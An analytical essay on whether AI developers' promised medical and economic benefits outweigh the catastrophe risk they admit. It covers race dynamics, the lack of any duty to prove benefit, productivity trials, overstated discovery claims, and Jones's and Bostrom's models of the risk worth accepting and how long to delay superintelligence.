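Suppose AI would bring cures 40 years early and carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that if Anthropic closed, a rival would reach the same point six months later. Anthropic then contributes half a year of the benefit, or one-eightieth of the total. In the American cancer example, that is still about 250,000 lives, a great deal of good for one company. Anthropic might also lower the risk from 21% to 20% by making its rivals more careful, or raise it from 19% to 20% by making them hurry.

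Someone defending Anthropic can compare benefits with risks for the whole technology, weighing 40 years against the full 20%, or for Anthropic alone, weighing half a year against a change of one percentage point. Both comparisons are legitimate, but weighing the 40 years against only the one point is not. A company mixes the two comparisons if it promises to end cancer when it talks about benefits but says somebody else would have built the technology when it talks about danger.

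Adding up the difference each company makes on its own can also greatly understate their combined effect. If five companies are all about six months apart, each can truthfully say that it makes little difference, even though together they produce every cure and the entire risk. The argument that "the others would do it anyway" doesn't work for a government that can regulate all five, because it can consider what would happen if none of them did.

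Developers who claim that others would go ahead anyway are making a prediction about people who are making the same prediction. In Carlsmith's simple example of a race between two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the other country is rushing, you have a reason to rush too, because doing so lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. But if it is going slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning is unlikely to be worth that.

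In this game, each side wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. An ordinary arms race is worse, because each side does better by building no matter what the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states and reaches a related result: if the risk of catastrophe is high enough, a state that cares only about its own interests does best by pausing. How high the risk must be depends partly on how far apart the rivals are. The model's main estimate of that risk is 15%, which is within the range that AI developers' leaders have given.

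These models leave out a good deal, including governments that don't believe in the danger and will rush whatever the others do, and secret cheating that could ruin an agreement. Amodei may be right that authoritarian countries would keep going. But a chief executive who tells everyone that rivals will never slow down makes them a little less likely to slow down, and so helps create the baseline that makes his own company look harmless.

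### Other uses of the money

The money could also have paid for treatments that already work. Amodei praises PEPFAR, the American programme that provides HIV treatment abroad, and the Gates Foundation, and says such programmes have saved tens of millions of lives. The American government has spent more than $100 billion on PEPFAR since 2003 and credits it with saving about 25 million people, which works out to over $4,000 a life. At $4,500 a life, the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation has promised for curing diseases and AI resilience would save about 5.6 million people. This would require no new discoveries, because the drugs exist and the difficulty is paying for them and delivering them.

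Some of the largest gains against cancer are of the same kind. Siegel and colleagues estimate that smoking will cause about 183,000 American cancer deaths in 2026, or 29% of the total. A vaccine can nearly eliminate cervical cancer, yet the disease is more than twice as common in Mississippi as in Massachusetts. According to a study that Siegel and colleagues cite, the death rate from bowel cancer among black Americans would fall by 19% if their screening were as good as that of white Americans.

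This comparison is unfair to AI in one way. A pension fund that sells its shares in an AI company will buy other shares, not HIV drugs, so most of the money invested in AI was never available for saving lives. AI may also increase the amount available. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and they would have far less to give if the company had failed. And if AI cured most diseases, it would save many more people than any existing programme could. But governments and charities do choose between funding AI and funding existing treatments. When they fund AI to improve health, they should expect it to save more lives than the same money would save through those treatments.

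## Who checks the benefit claims?

Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine works. Congress added this requirement in 1962. Before then, companies had to show only that their drugs were safe.

Before a drug trial, the company states which patients it will treat, what it will measure (the endpoint) and when. Fixing the endpoint early stops the company from searching the results for something that happened to improve. A computer assigns each patient at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment, so the groups differ only by chance and by what they take. After the trial, FDA staff analyse the data themselves and sometimes ask a panel of outside experts to discuss hard cases in public.

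A drug's maker pays for the trials, and its fees help fund the FDA's review, so this system is less independent than it sounds. It works mainly because the maker can't change the endpoint after seeing the data and doesn't decide whether the drug has passed. Until the drug passes, only volunteers who have agreed to the risk take it.

### What the law requires of AI developers

AI developers don't have to prove that their general models do any good before releasing them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will go further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier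 AI* (July 2026). All three laws concern safety, and none requires evidence of benefit.

Narrow rules cover some benefit claims. A company that sells software for diagnosing disease usually has to satisfy the FDA, and American advertisers need a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products. If OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT doubles a lawyer's output, it would need evidence. An essay predicting the end of cancer is much harder to treat as an advertisement.

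The closest thing to a general duty comes from company law. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and OpenAI became one in the conversion that NYU Law (2026) describes. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, the board's standards for measuring progress, "objective factual information" based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success in meeting the objectives.

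This is a sensible outline for a benefit report, but the board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or use anyone else's standard unless its charter or bylaws require it. According to the law firm guide Cooley GO, no audit is required, but companies need data to support their claims.

The public, including patients counting on a cure, can't enforce the duty to balance profit against public benefit either. In a listed company, only shareholders who together own 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over it. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) gives Anthropic's valuation as $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. Even shareholders who meet it would probably lose, because directors without a conflict of interest satisfy the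 duty by making any informed decision except one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

### What investors can sue over

Securities law protects people who buy shares, and it regulates forecasts only loosely. A company may not make a forecast it doesn't believe, or mislead investors by leaving out facts it knows, but an honest forecast isn't unlawful just because it turns out wrong. Since 1995, a federal statute has also shielded listed companies from most private lawsuits over forecasts that they label as forecasts and accompany with meaningful warnings. The statute excludes a company's first sale of shares to the public, so it didn't cover Anthropic's prospectus, although courts often give similar weight to clear warnings in those offerings.

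Judges also dismiss lawsuits over statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, which lawyers call puffery. A promise of "potentially curing" a list of diseases, with no date, is probably protected. A forecast that cancer deaths would fall by 95% by 2036 would carry more legal risk. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, which makes them less useful to anyone weighing them against the risk of catastrophe.

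Jill Lepore (莱波雷, 2026), in *Anthropic上市与天堂的货币化*, compares the prospectus with one from 1833. John Adolphus Etzler, a German inventor who had moved to the United States, offered $20 shares in an association for improving the human condition. He promised to show within ten years how sun, wind and sea could supply everything people needed without labour. Because he had set a deadline, anyone could see by 1843 that he was wrong.

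### Strict tests for AI, faster approval for its cures

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei proposes much stronger checks on AI than any state has adopted. He compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. A qualified third party would have to test models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

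Amodei proposed these as laws, and Anthropic promised money to support them. They would subject the company's own products to an authority it doesn't control. But drugs, one of the products he compares AI to, have to pass tests of both benefit and safety, and his proposals include only a safety test. A model that passed on all four dangers could go on sale even if it did nothing useful.

Ordinary software companies, such as games developers, don't have to prove that their products improve lives. That is reasonable, because customers can judge the products for themselves and bystanders lose little if the customers are wrong. The FDA demands proof of benefit partly because a drug carries a risk that patients can't easily judge. By Amodei's account, powerful AI also carries such a risk, and it falls on people who never bought the product.

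He worries more about regulators slowing progress on the medicines that AI will help discover than about their missing a danger. He wants the FDA and its European counterpart to set standards now for replacing some experiments with AI. One example is the synthetic control arm, in which researchers compare treated patients with a group built from existing data instead of recruiting people to go without the drug. Another is the surrogate endpoint, an early marker such as bone density.

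Most of this doesn't depend on his forecasts. Regulators can decide today how accurately a simulation must predict real trials before they will accept it, and if no simulation ever gets that good, patients lose nothing. Amodei goes further when he writes that "if my predictions about AI are correct", many treatments will soon "work really well out of the blue", and that regulators should not be excessively sceptical of them. This uses the promised benefit as a reason to relax the check on whether the benefit is real. As Amodei himself argues, a small trial can show that a treatment works really well, so regulators have the least reason to take such treatments on trust.

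Surrogate endpoints have misled doctors before. In the 1980s many survivors of heart attacks took encainide or flecainide because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. In a randomised trial reported in 1989, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo. AI might well find better surrogates, but the only way to know is to follow patients to the real outcome, at least for the first few drugs that rely on a new surrogate.

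### Two or three times more productive?

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that scientists were already reporting that AI had made them "two or three times more productive". This is a claim about what scientists say, and a randomised trial the following month showed that such reports can be far from the truth.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers working on large software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random, with even odds, whether to allow AI on each task. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, nobody could make AI look good by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

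The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

Becker and colleagues discuss the trial's limits at length. The programmers weren't laboratory scientists, they knew their projects unusually well, and the AI tools dated from early 2025. Other trials found gains. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Google reported that its own engineers finished a set task about 21% faster with AI tools. The most durable result from the 2025 trial is that experienced people who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

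METR, the AI evaluation group where Becker and colleagues work, started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR, 2026). Programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR calls these numbers unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour was also a reason. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks in case the coin flip assigned them to be done without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore lacked the tasks on which AI would have helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late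 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to correct for this and estimated speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the assumptions.

Even the most favourable end of METR's range, a 38% cut in the time a task takes, falls short of the 50% cut that would double a programmer's productivity. But models have improved a great deal since 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. He also notes that no other person checked the mathematics, only Claude, which is Anthropic's own model.

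METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers that spring. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap makes sense because people use AI for tasks that it makes easy and that they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even though the chart hardly matters to her project. METR examined the seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could see the public work of two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

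Altman was probably right that scientists in 2025 were saying AI made them two or three times more productive, but no controlled trial has shown that it did. By late 2026 it may be true of some programmers and AI researchers, but the people needed to test this are increasingly unwilling to join a control group that works without AI.

### Patents, crystals and Erdős problems

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to provide the missing evidence that AI speeds up science. It described a large company that had given an AI tool to its 1,018 materials scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Two prominent MIT economists praised the paper.

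In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew the materials industry raised doubts about the data, and the economists took them to MIT. In May the university announced that it had "no confidence" in the source of the data or in the results, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. No AI company had written the paper, and the episode doesn't show that AI fails to help materials scientists. But for six months the paper was the best evidence for one of the industry's central promises, and few readers could have checked it, because it didn't name the company and the data weren't public.

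In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI tool GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, including about 380,000 stable ones that might be useful in batteries or computer chips. It called this equivalent to nearly 800 years of knowledge. Two materials scientists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many of the crystals were minor variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

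DeepMind deserves some credit for publishing the stable structures and reporting that other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. Its predictions of stability may be quite good. The overstatement was in treating predicted crystals as discovered materials and assuming those materials were useful.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, which is useful but isn't new mathematics. Weil deleted the post.

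Bloom needed only a few hours and no access to OpenAI to check the claim, because it named specific problems and the earlier papers were public. Seven months later, an OpenAI model did disprove one of Erdős's conjectures, and this time outside mathematicians verified the proof.

### Storms and proofs

Hurricane forecasts are the best example of a benefit claim that held up when checked. After every season, the US National Hurricane Center reconstructs each storm's path and measures how far the forecasts missed. Forecasters must commit to a forecast before the storm arrives, so nobody can drop the bad ones later, and forecasts for the same storm can be compared. Up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's five-day forecasts of storms' paths had errors up to 30% smaller than the center's official forecasts, and its model predicted storms' strength about as well as the center did, according to Michael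 Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026).

The center's forecasters could see the AI's predictions, so the comparison, if anything, understates the model's advantage over people working without it. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. An extra day can save lives if people use it to leave, but the scoring doesn't measure whether they do. The model is also narrow. Still, the claim has a quantity, a date and a baseline, and someone outside Google does the scoring.

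Machine-checked proofs are even harder to fake, because the checker gives the same result whoever wrote the proof. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), Sophie Huiberts reported that OpenAI's November disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about the number of edges one must follow between corners of a many-sided shape, passed the proof checker Lean. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement given to Lean is the one they care about. They also have to work out who deserves the credit, which was the problem with OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof.

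### How independent are the checkers?

Few of the people who assess AI's benefits are free of a developer's money and control, and those who are usually see the least.

| Position of the checker | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | Google's trial on its own engineers, Anthropic's staff surveys | The company decides what to measure and publish |
| Paid by the company | Innovation Growth Lab's study of AlphaFold | The checker may want more work |
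| Outside, with access | METR's risk assessments for developers | The company can withdraw access |
| Outside, without access | Bloom, Cheetham and Seshadri, the National Hurricane Center | They can check only what is public |

Companies' own checks have some value. Google ran a randomised trial, which most outside commentators have not done. Anthropic has an institute that studies how people use AI and how it affects jobs. Anthropic announced that its co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute as Head of Public Benefit. His staff can see how people use Claude in far more detail than any university can. But when Anthropic measured its own productivity gains, it surveyed fewer than 20 people for two of its models and polled 130 on the office messaging system for a third, according to METR. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, adds that Anthropic's count of code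 changes per engineer measures the volume of output rather than productivity.

METR didn't need developers' permission to run its productivity trials, because it could give programmers tools that were already on sale. But it says AI companies have given it access to their models and free tokens for using them. Those tokens are worth money, so METR isn't completely independent. Still, it published the least flattering trial of AI's effect on programmers, which is decent evidence that the free tokens haven't swayed its conclusions.

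Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of five trustees meant to hold the company to its mission. According to Anthropic (2026), they own no shares in the company, and Ben Bernanke, who used to run the US Federal Reserve, joined them in July. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth, who needs the approval of a committee that the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told her that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of the board. The trustees are better placed than most to question the company's claims about benefits, but Anthropic created the trust, so it isn't independent of the company.

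### Anthropic's account of its own benefits

The trustees also wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Delaware required only a statement to shareholders every two years, so the company is doing more than it has to by publishing a report every year. Its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that it has made significant progress but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

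In her foreword, she writes that the World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to write its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. She also describes a team in Burkina Faso that turned clinic registers into digital charts with Claude's help and noticed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. The charts also showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present, a gap the team is investigating.

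These are real uses, and they are much more concrete than a promise to cure disease. The Ebola example also has a baseline. But saving an hour on a report doesn't necessarily save a patient, and the foreword doesn't say whether anyone recovered who would otherwise have died. Ordinary software could also have drawn the charts in Burkina Faso if someone had had the time to type in the registers.

She also writes that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws. Outsiders could check this claim further because Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had reached the software's maintainers. The ledger may not cover all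 33,000. Even so, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and a criminal who finds it before then may do great harm.

The goals are hard to audit. The web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* lists five, which the company calls pillars. One is that AI brings "unprecedented economic growth" and that this prosperity lets everyone pursue a good life. An auditor would need to know how much growth, by when, and how much of it had to come from Claude.

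### Could anyone audit a benefit?

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, wants Anthropic to file a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus. It would cover harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. He and the charity Oxfam have built a register of 103 such risks, noting who was harmed and whether a remedy exists. His examples include people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor whose skills faded because he relied on software. Anthropic would also have to disclose who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

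Chakravorti meant this mainly as a statement of harm, and several of his examples had nothing to do with Anthropic. But he also points out that companies can oversell productivity gains by ignoring the time it takes to check the AI's work. If an AI saves an accountant three hours and she spends two of them looking for its mistakes, the benefit is one hour.

A statement of both benefits and risks would not need a new law. Delaware already requires a statement with objectives, standards, facts and an assessment, and it lets a company's bylaws require that the statement be public and certified by a third party. Anthropic or OpenAI could adopt both rules whenever its board and shareholders agreed. For every claimed benefit, the certifier could then ask what happened, how much of it the AI caused, what people would have done without it, and what it cost to check.

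An auditor could examine a forecast of medical progress, even though the benefits that matter most lie in the future and nobody can audit a cure that doesn't exist. Accountants already audit estimates of the future every year, such as what a company will owe its pensioners in 2060. They can't know how long the pensioners will live, but they check that the company used a reasonable method, told them everything relevant and didn't change its assumptions to flatter the result. An auditor of a medical forecast could similarly ask how much time it allows for trials and where the figure of ten times as many discoveries comes from.

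Developers could also register forecasts in advance, as drug makers register trials. Each forecast would give a result, a date and a probability, and an outsider would score it when the date came. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the result happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A chief executive who gave ten results a 90% chance, and saw five of them happen, would score 0.41. Someone who admitted ignorance by saying 50% every time would do better, scoring 0.25.

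A good record on small forecasts wouldn't prove the large ones, since a developer could predict next year's drug candidates well and still be wrong about the end of disease. Developers might also start to favour benefits that are easy to count. They could still start by checking the claims that can be tested soonest, such as Altman's hope for a candidate treatment within a couple of years.

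## Would the promised benefits outweigh the admitted risk?

Suppose AI would deliver all the promised health and wealth unless it killed everyone first. Whether to build it would then be largely a matter of arithmetic, but two calculations about the same people and the same risk can support opposite decisions if they compare building AI with different alternatives.

### Now or never

The simplest version of the choice is between building powerful AI today and never building it. Let L₀ be the average number of years that people now alive have left without AI, L₁ the average with AI that works, and p the probability that AI kills everyone at once. If humanity builds AI, people get L₁ years with probability 1 − p and none otherwise, so they can expect (1 − p) × L₁ years. This is more than L₀ as long as p is below 1 − L₀/L₁, which is the break-even risk.

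A 35-year-old who would otherwise die at 75 has 40 years left. If AI doubled lifespans to 150, as Amodei predicts, she would have 115. Her expected remaining years would increase as long as the risk of AI killing her immediately was below 1 − 40/115, or about 65%. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. Even if that entire 25% were immediate extinction, she could expect 0.75 × 115, or about 86 years, which is more than twice the 40 she has now.

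### Now or next year

Suppose the choice is between building AI today and building it in a year, after more safety research. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. That is 0.76% of about 8.2 billion people, close to Carlsmith's 0.75%.

By Carlsmith's reasoning, waiting a year is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The true threshold is a little lower, because some of the people who die during the wait might have been killed by AI anyway. If the risk of extinction is 25%, the threshold is about 0.57 percentage points.

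| Choice | Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected years of life per person |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AI | None | 40 |
| Build it now | 25% | 86.3 |
| Wait a year, and research achieves nothing | 25% | 85.6 |
| Wait a year, and research helps slightly | 24% | 86.7 |
| Wait a year, and research helps more | 20% | 91.3 |
| Wait a year, and research halves the risk | 12.5% | 99.9 |

The table leaves out the year that people live through while they wait, which would favour waiting slightly more.

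Building now gains 46 years per person compared with never building. But waiting a year for more research is better still, even if that research lowers the risk only from 25% to 24%. Both comparisons use the same people, promised benefits and starting risk, and differ only in the alternative to building now.

### What is faster growth worth?

Counting only years of life leaves out wealth, which is most of what Altman and Musk promise. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models wealth and survival together to ask how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. An economics journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. Jones began with a rough calculation whose result surprised him, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research.

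In Jones's simpler model, a society decides how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year the AI runs, consumption (what people buy and use) grows at a rate g, and there is a probability δ of extinction. Jones sets g at 10%, five times the usual American rate.

Jones then needs the value of a year of life, v, measured in years of consumption. Economists estimate it from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. He uses about $250,000 for a year of an American's life. An American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

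Running the AI for one more year brings a loss of δ × v and a gain of g, so society should continue as long as v is less than g/δ. If the risk δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and running the AI is worthwhile at first because v starts at 6. But v rises as people get richer, because life becomes more precious compared with money, and society should stop when v reaches 10. If δ is 2%, g/δ is only 5, so society should never start. Jones says he made up both values of δ. Within the range of reasonable guesses, doubling the risk can change the answer from decades of AI to none.

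How soon v reaches 10 depends on γ (gamma), the term economists use for how fast extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. An extra $1,000 matters more to a cleaner than to a millionaire. If γ is 1, the value of an extra dollar halves each time a person's consumption doubles, and if γ is 2, it falls to a quarter.

If AI carries a 1% extinction risk each year and γ, which measures risk aversion, is 1, Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With γ at 2, he finds that society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk of extinction.

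The difference is so large because, when γ is 2, extra consumption can raise the value of life only up to a limit. If a year of average American life today counts as 6, a year with infinite consumption counts as only 7. Someone with these preferences would refuse any gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of death, however large the payoff. When γ is 1, there is no limit, and the same person would accept a 50% chance of death for about 400 times as much consumption. Jones finds some consequences of the lower value unappealing, and many economists assume a higher one.

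### Why a longer life counts for more than wealth

In Jones's richer model, society takes the whole risk at once, when it switches the AI on. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is total well-being without AI and U₁ is total well-being with AI that works. This is the now-or-never formula with well-being in place of years. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones also gives each year's well-being about 1% less weight than the year before. AI that works brings either 10% annual growth or infinite wealth at once, and it may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years.

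| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and twice the lifespan | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and twice the lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, infinite wealth would raise the value of a year from 6 to 7, which by itself would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth would provide half of that gain without AI, so the justified risk is only 7.1%.

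Longer life has no such ceiling, because a healthy year at 150 can be worth as much as a healthy year at 50. Lower mortality and extinction risk both change how many years people live, so they are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". With the 1% discount, cutting the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the value of a life from 50 undiscounted years to about 67. The break-even risk is then 1 − 50/67, or about 25%, even if AI makes nobody richer.

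Abundance is a poor justification for a risk as large as developers admit. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Unless the benefit of extra money falls unusually slowly as people get richer, even infinite wealth would not be worth that risk. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the medical promises, especially the promise of a much longer life, for which Amodei's evidence is among his weakest.

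Jones's averages hide large differences between people. He points out that someone in a very poor country has much more to gain from growth than an average American and would reasonably accept a bigger gamble. This doesn't settle whether anyone is entitled to add up different people's gains and losses to reach one answer for everybody.

Jones's calculation also addresses whether to use AI but not when. He mentions that it may be best to wait until research can't lower the risk any further, and only then apply his cut-offs. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended the model to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 he reported a mistake in his code, which had produced good answers rather than the best ones. In the corrected results, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

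In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) lists a later paper he wrote on how much to spend on reducing the risk. His earlier figures suggest a large sum. If a 40-year-old American's remaining life is worth $10 million, removing a one-percentage-point chance of death is worth $100,000 to her, or two and a half years of her consumption.

Sytsma estimates that a year's delay would lose output equal to about 60% of GDP, or roughly $54,000 per American. By the same figures, that loss is equivalent to about half a percentage point of extinction risk. If the deaths are also counted, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by about 1.3 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is still a small part of a 25% risk.

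### Bostrom's surgery

Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because a roulette player who puts down the gun is safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The surgery could kill the patient immediately, but the disease will be fatal without it. In response to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally claim that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

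He deliberately counts only the interests of people now alive and assumes that successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, healthy people of that age have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average, and the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

The break-even risk is much lower if the promised benefits are more modest. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* put it at 33% if AI only raises remaining life from 40 to 60 years, and 67% if it also makes life twice as good.

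The 97% also depends on valuing the years after 3000 as much as the next few. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, and face a constant yearly chance of death, Bostrom's break-even risk falls to about 44%. The 65% in the earlier example, with 115 years of remaining life, falls to about 30%. Amodei's 25% is then only slightly below the break-even risk. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so most people evidently do value distant years less.

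One version of his paper says these considerations make it "clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the other says "plausible". "Plausible" fits the evidence better because nobody knows whether a 1,400-year life is possible.

### How long should the patient wait?

A patient might postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom adds this choice by assuming that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. If AI starts with a 20% chance of killing everyone, his best delays are as follows:

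- If research removes 1% of the risk a year, launch at once.
- If it removes 10% a year, wait about eight months.
- If it removes 50% a year, wait 2.6 years.
- If it removes 90% a year, wait 1.3 years.

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate or slow pace. Waiting is pointless if the risk falls very slowly, and only a short wait is needed if it falls very fast. With a 95% starting risk and 10% annual progress in reducing it, for instance, the best delay is 15.5 years.

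In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch superintelligence is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly chance of death before superintelligence, m₁ is the yearly chance afterwards, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. A higher m₀ makes the acceptable risk larger, because more people die during the wait.

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5%, the constant rate that gives people an average of 40 more years. But only about 0.75% of people die each year, because the chance of death rises steeply with age and most of those deaths would come late. The lower figure is the right one for a delay of a few years, so Bostrom's choice overstates deaths during the wait by a factor of more than three. With the lower figure, the best delay at a 20% starting risk and 50% yearly safety progress rises from 2.6 to about 4.4 years.

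Bostrom also thinks a pause would do the most good once the dangerous system exists, because researchers could then test and adjust the system itself, and perhaps use it to help with their work, instead of studying only its weaker predecessors. He expects a burst of safety progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards general AI and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully.

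This advice requires someone to stop when it is most tempting to continue, with a finished product and rivals close behind. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are at most a few months apart, so a company that paused alone could not pause for long. He also lists many ways an enforced pause could go wrong. Work could move to less scrupulous countries, chips could pile up and cause a sudden leap when the pause ended, or a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

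A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would remove much of the reason to hurry. Bostrom supposes people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI and lose fewer lives than in ten years of waiting today. He gives no probability for such a breakthrough, although it could reverse his practical conclusion. Narrow AI might produce it, so a developer who thinks specialised tools will soon slow ageing has less reason to hurry towards general AI.

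The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Some of the paper's results fit that reading, but many of its models favour a pause.

### People who have not been born

Most importantly, these calculations leave out future people. Carlsmith calls it a "morally glaring omission" to ignore them when the risk is to humanity's entire future. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender of the paper replied that governments already use a narrower basis than Bostrom's, and that voters care little about people who might live in future millennia, or even about foreigners. That may be how governments decide, but it is no reason to think they decide well.

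Bostrom himself had made the case for future people in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). The universe could support enormous numbers of people for an extremely long time, so delaying the technology needed to settle it would lose a vast number of possible lives, though only a small fraction of the total. Extinction would lose all of them, so avoiding it matters more than speed.

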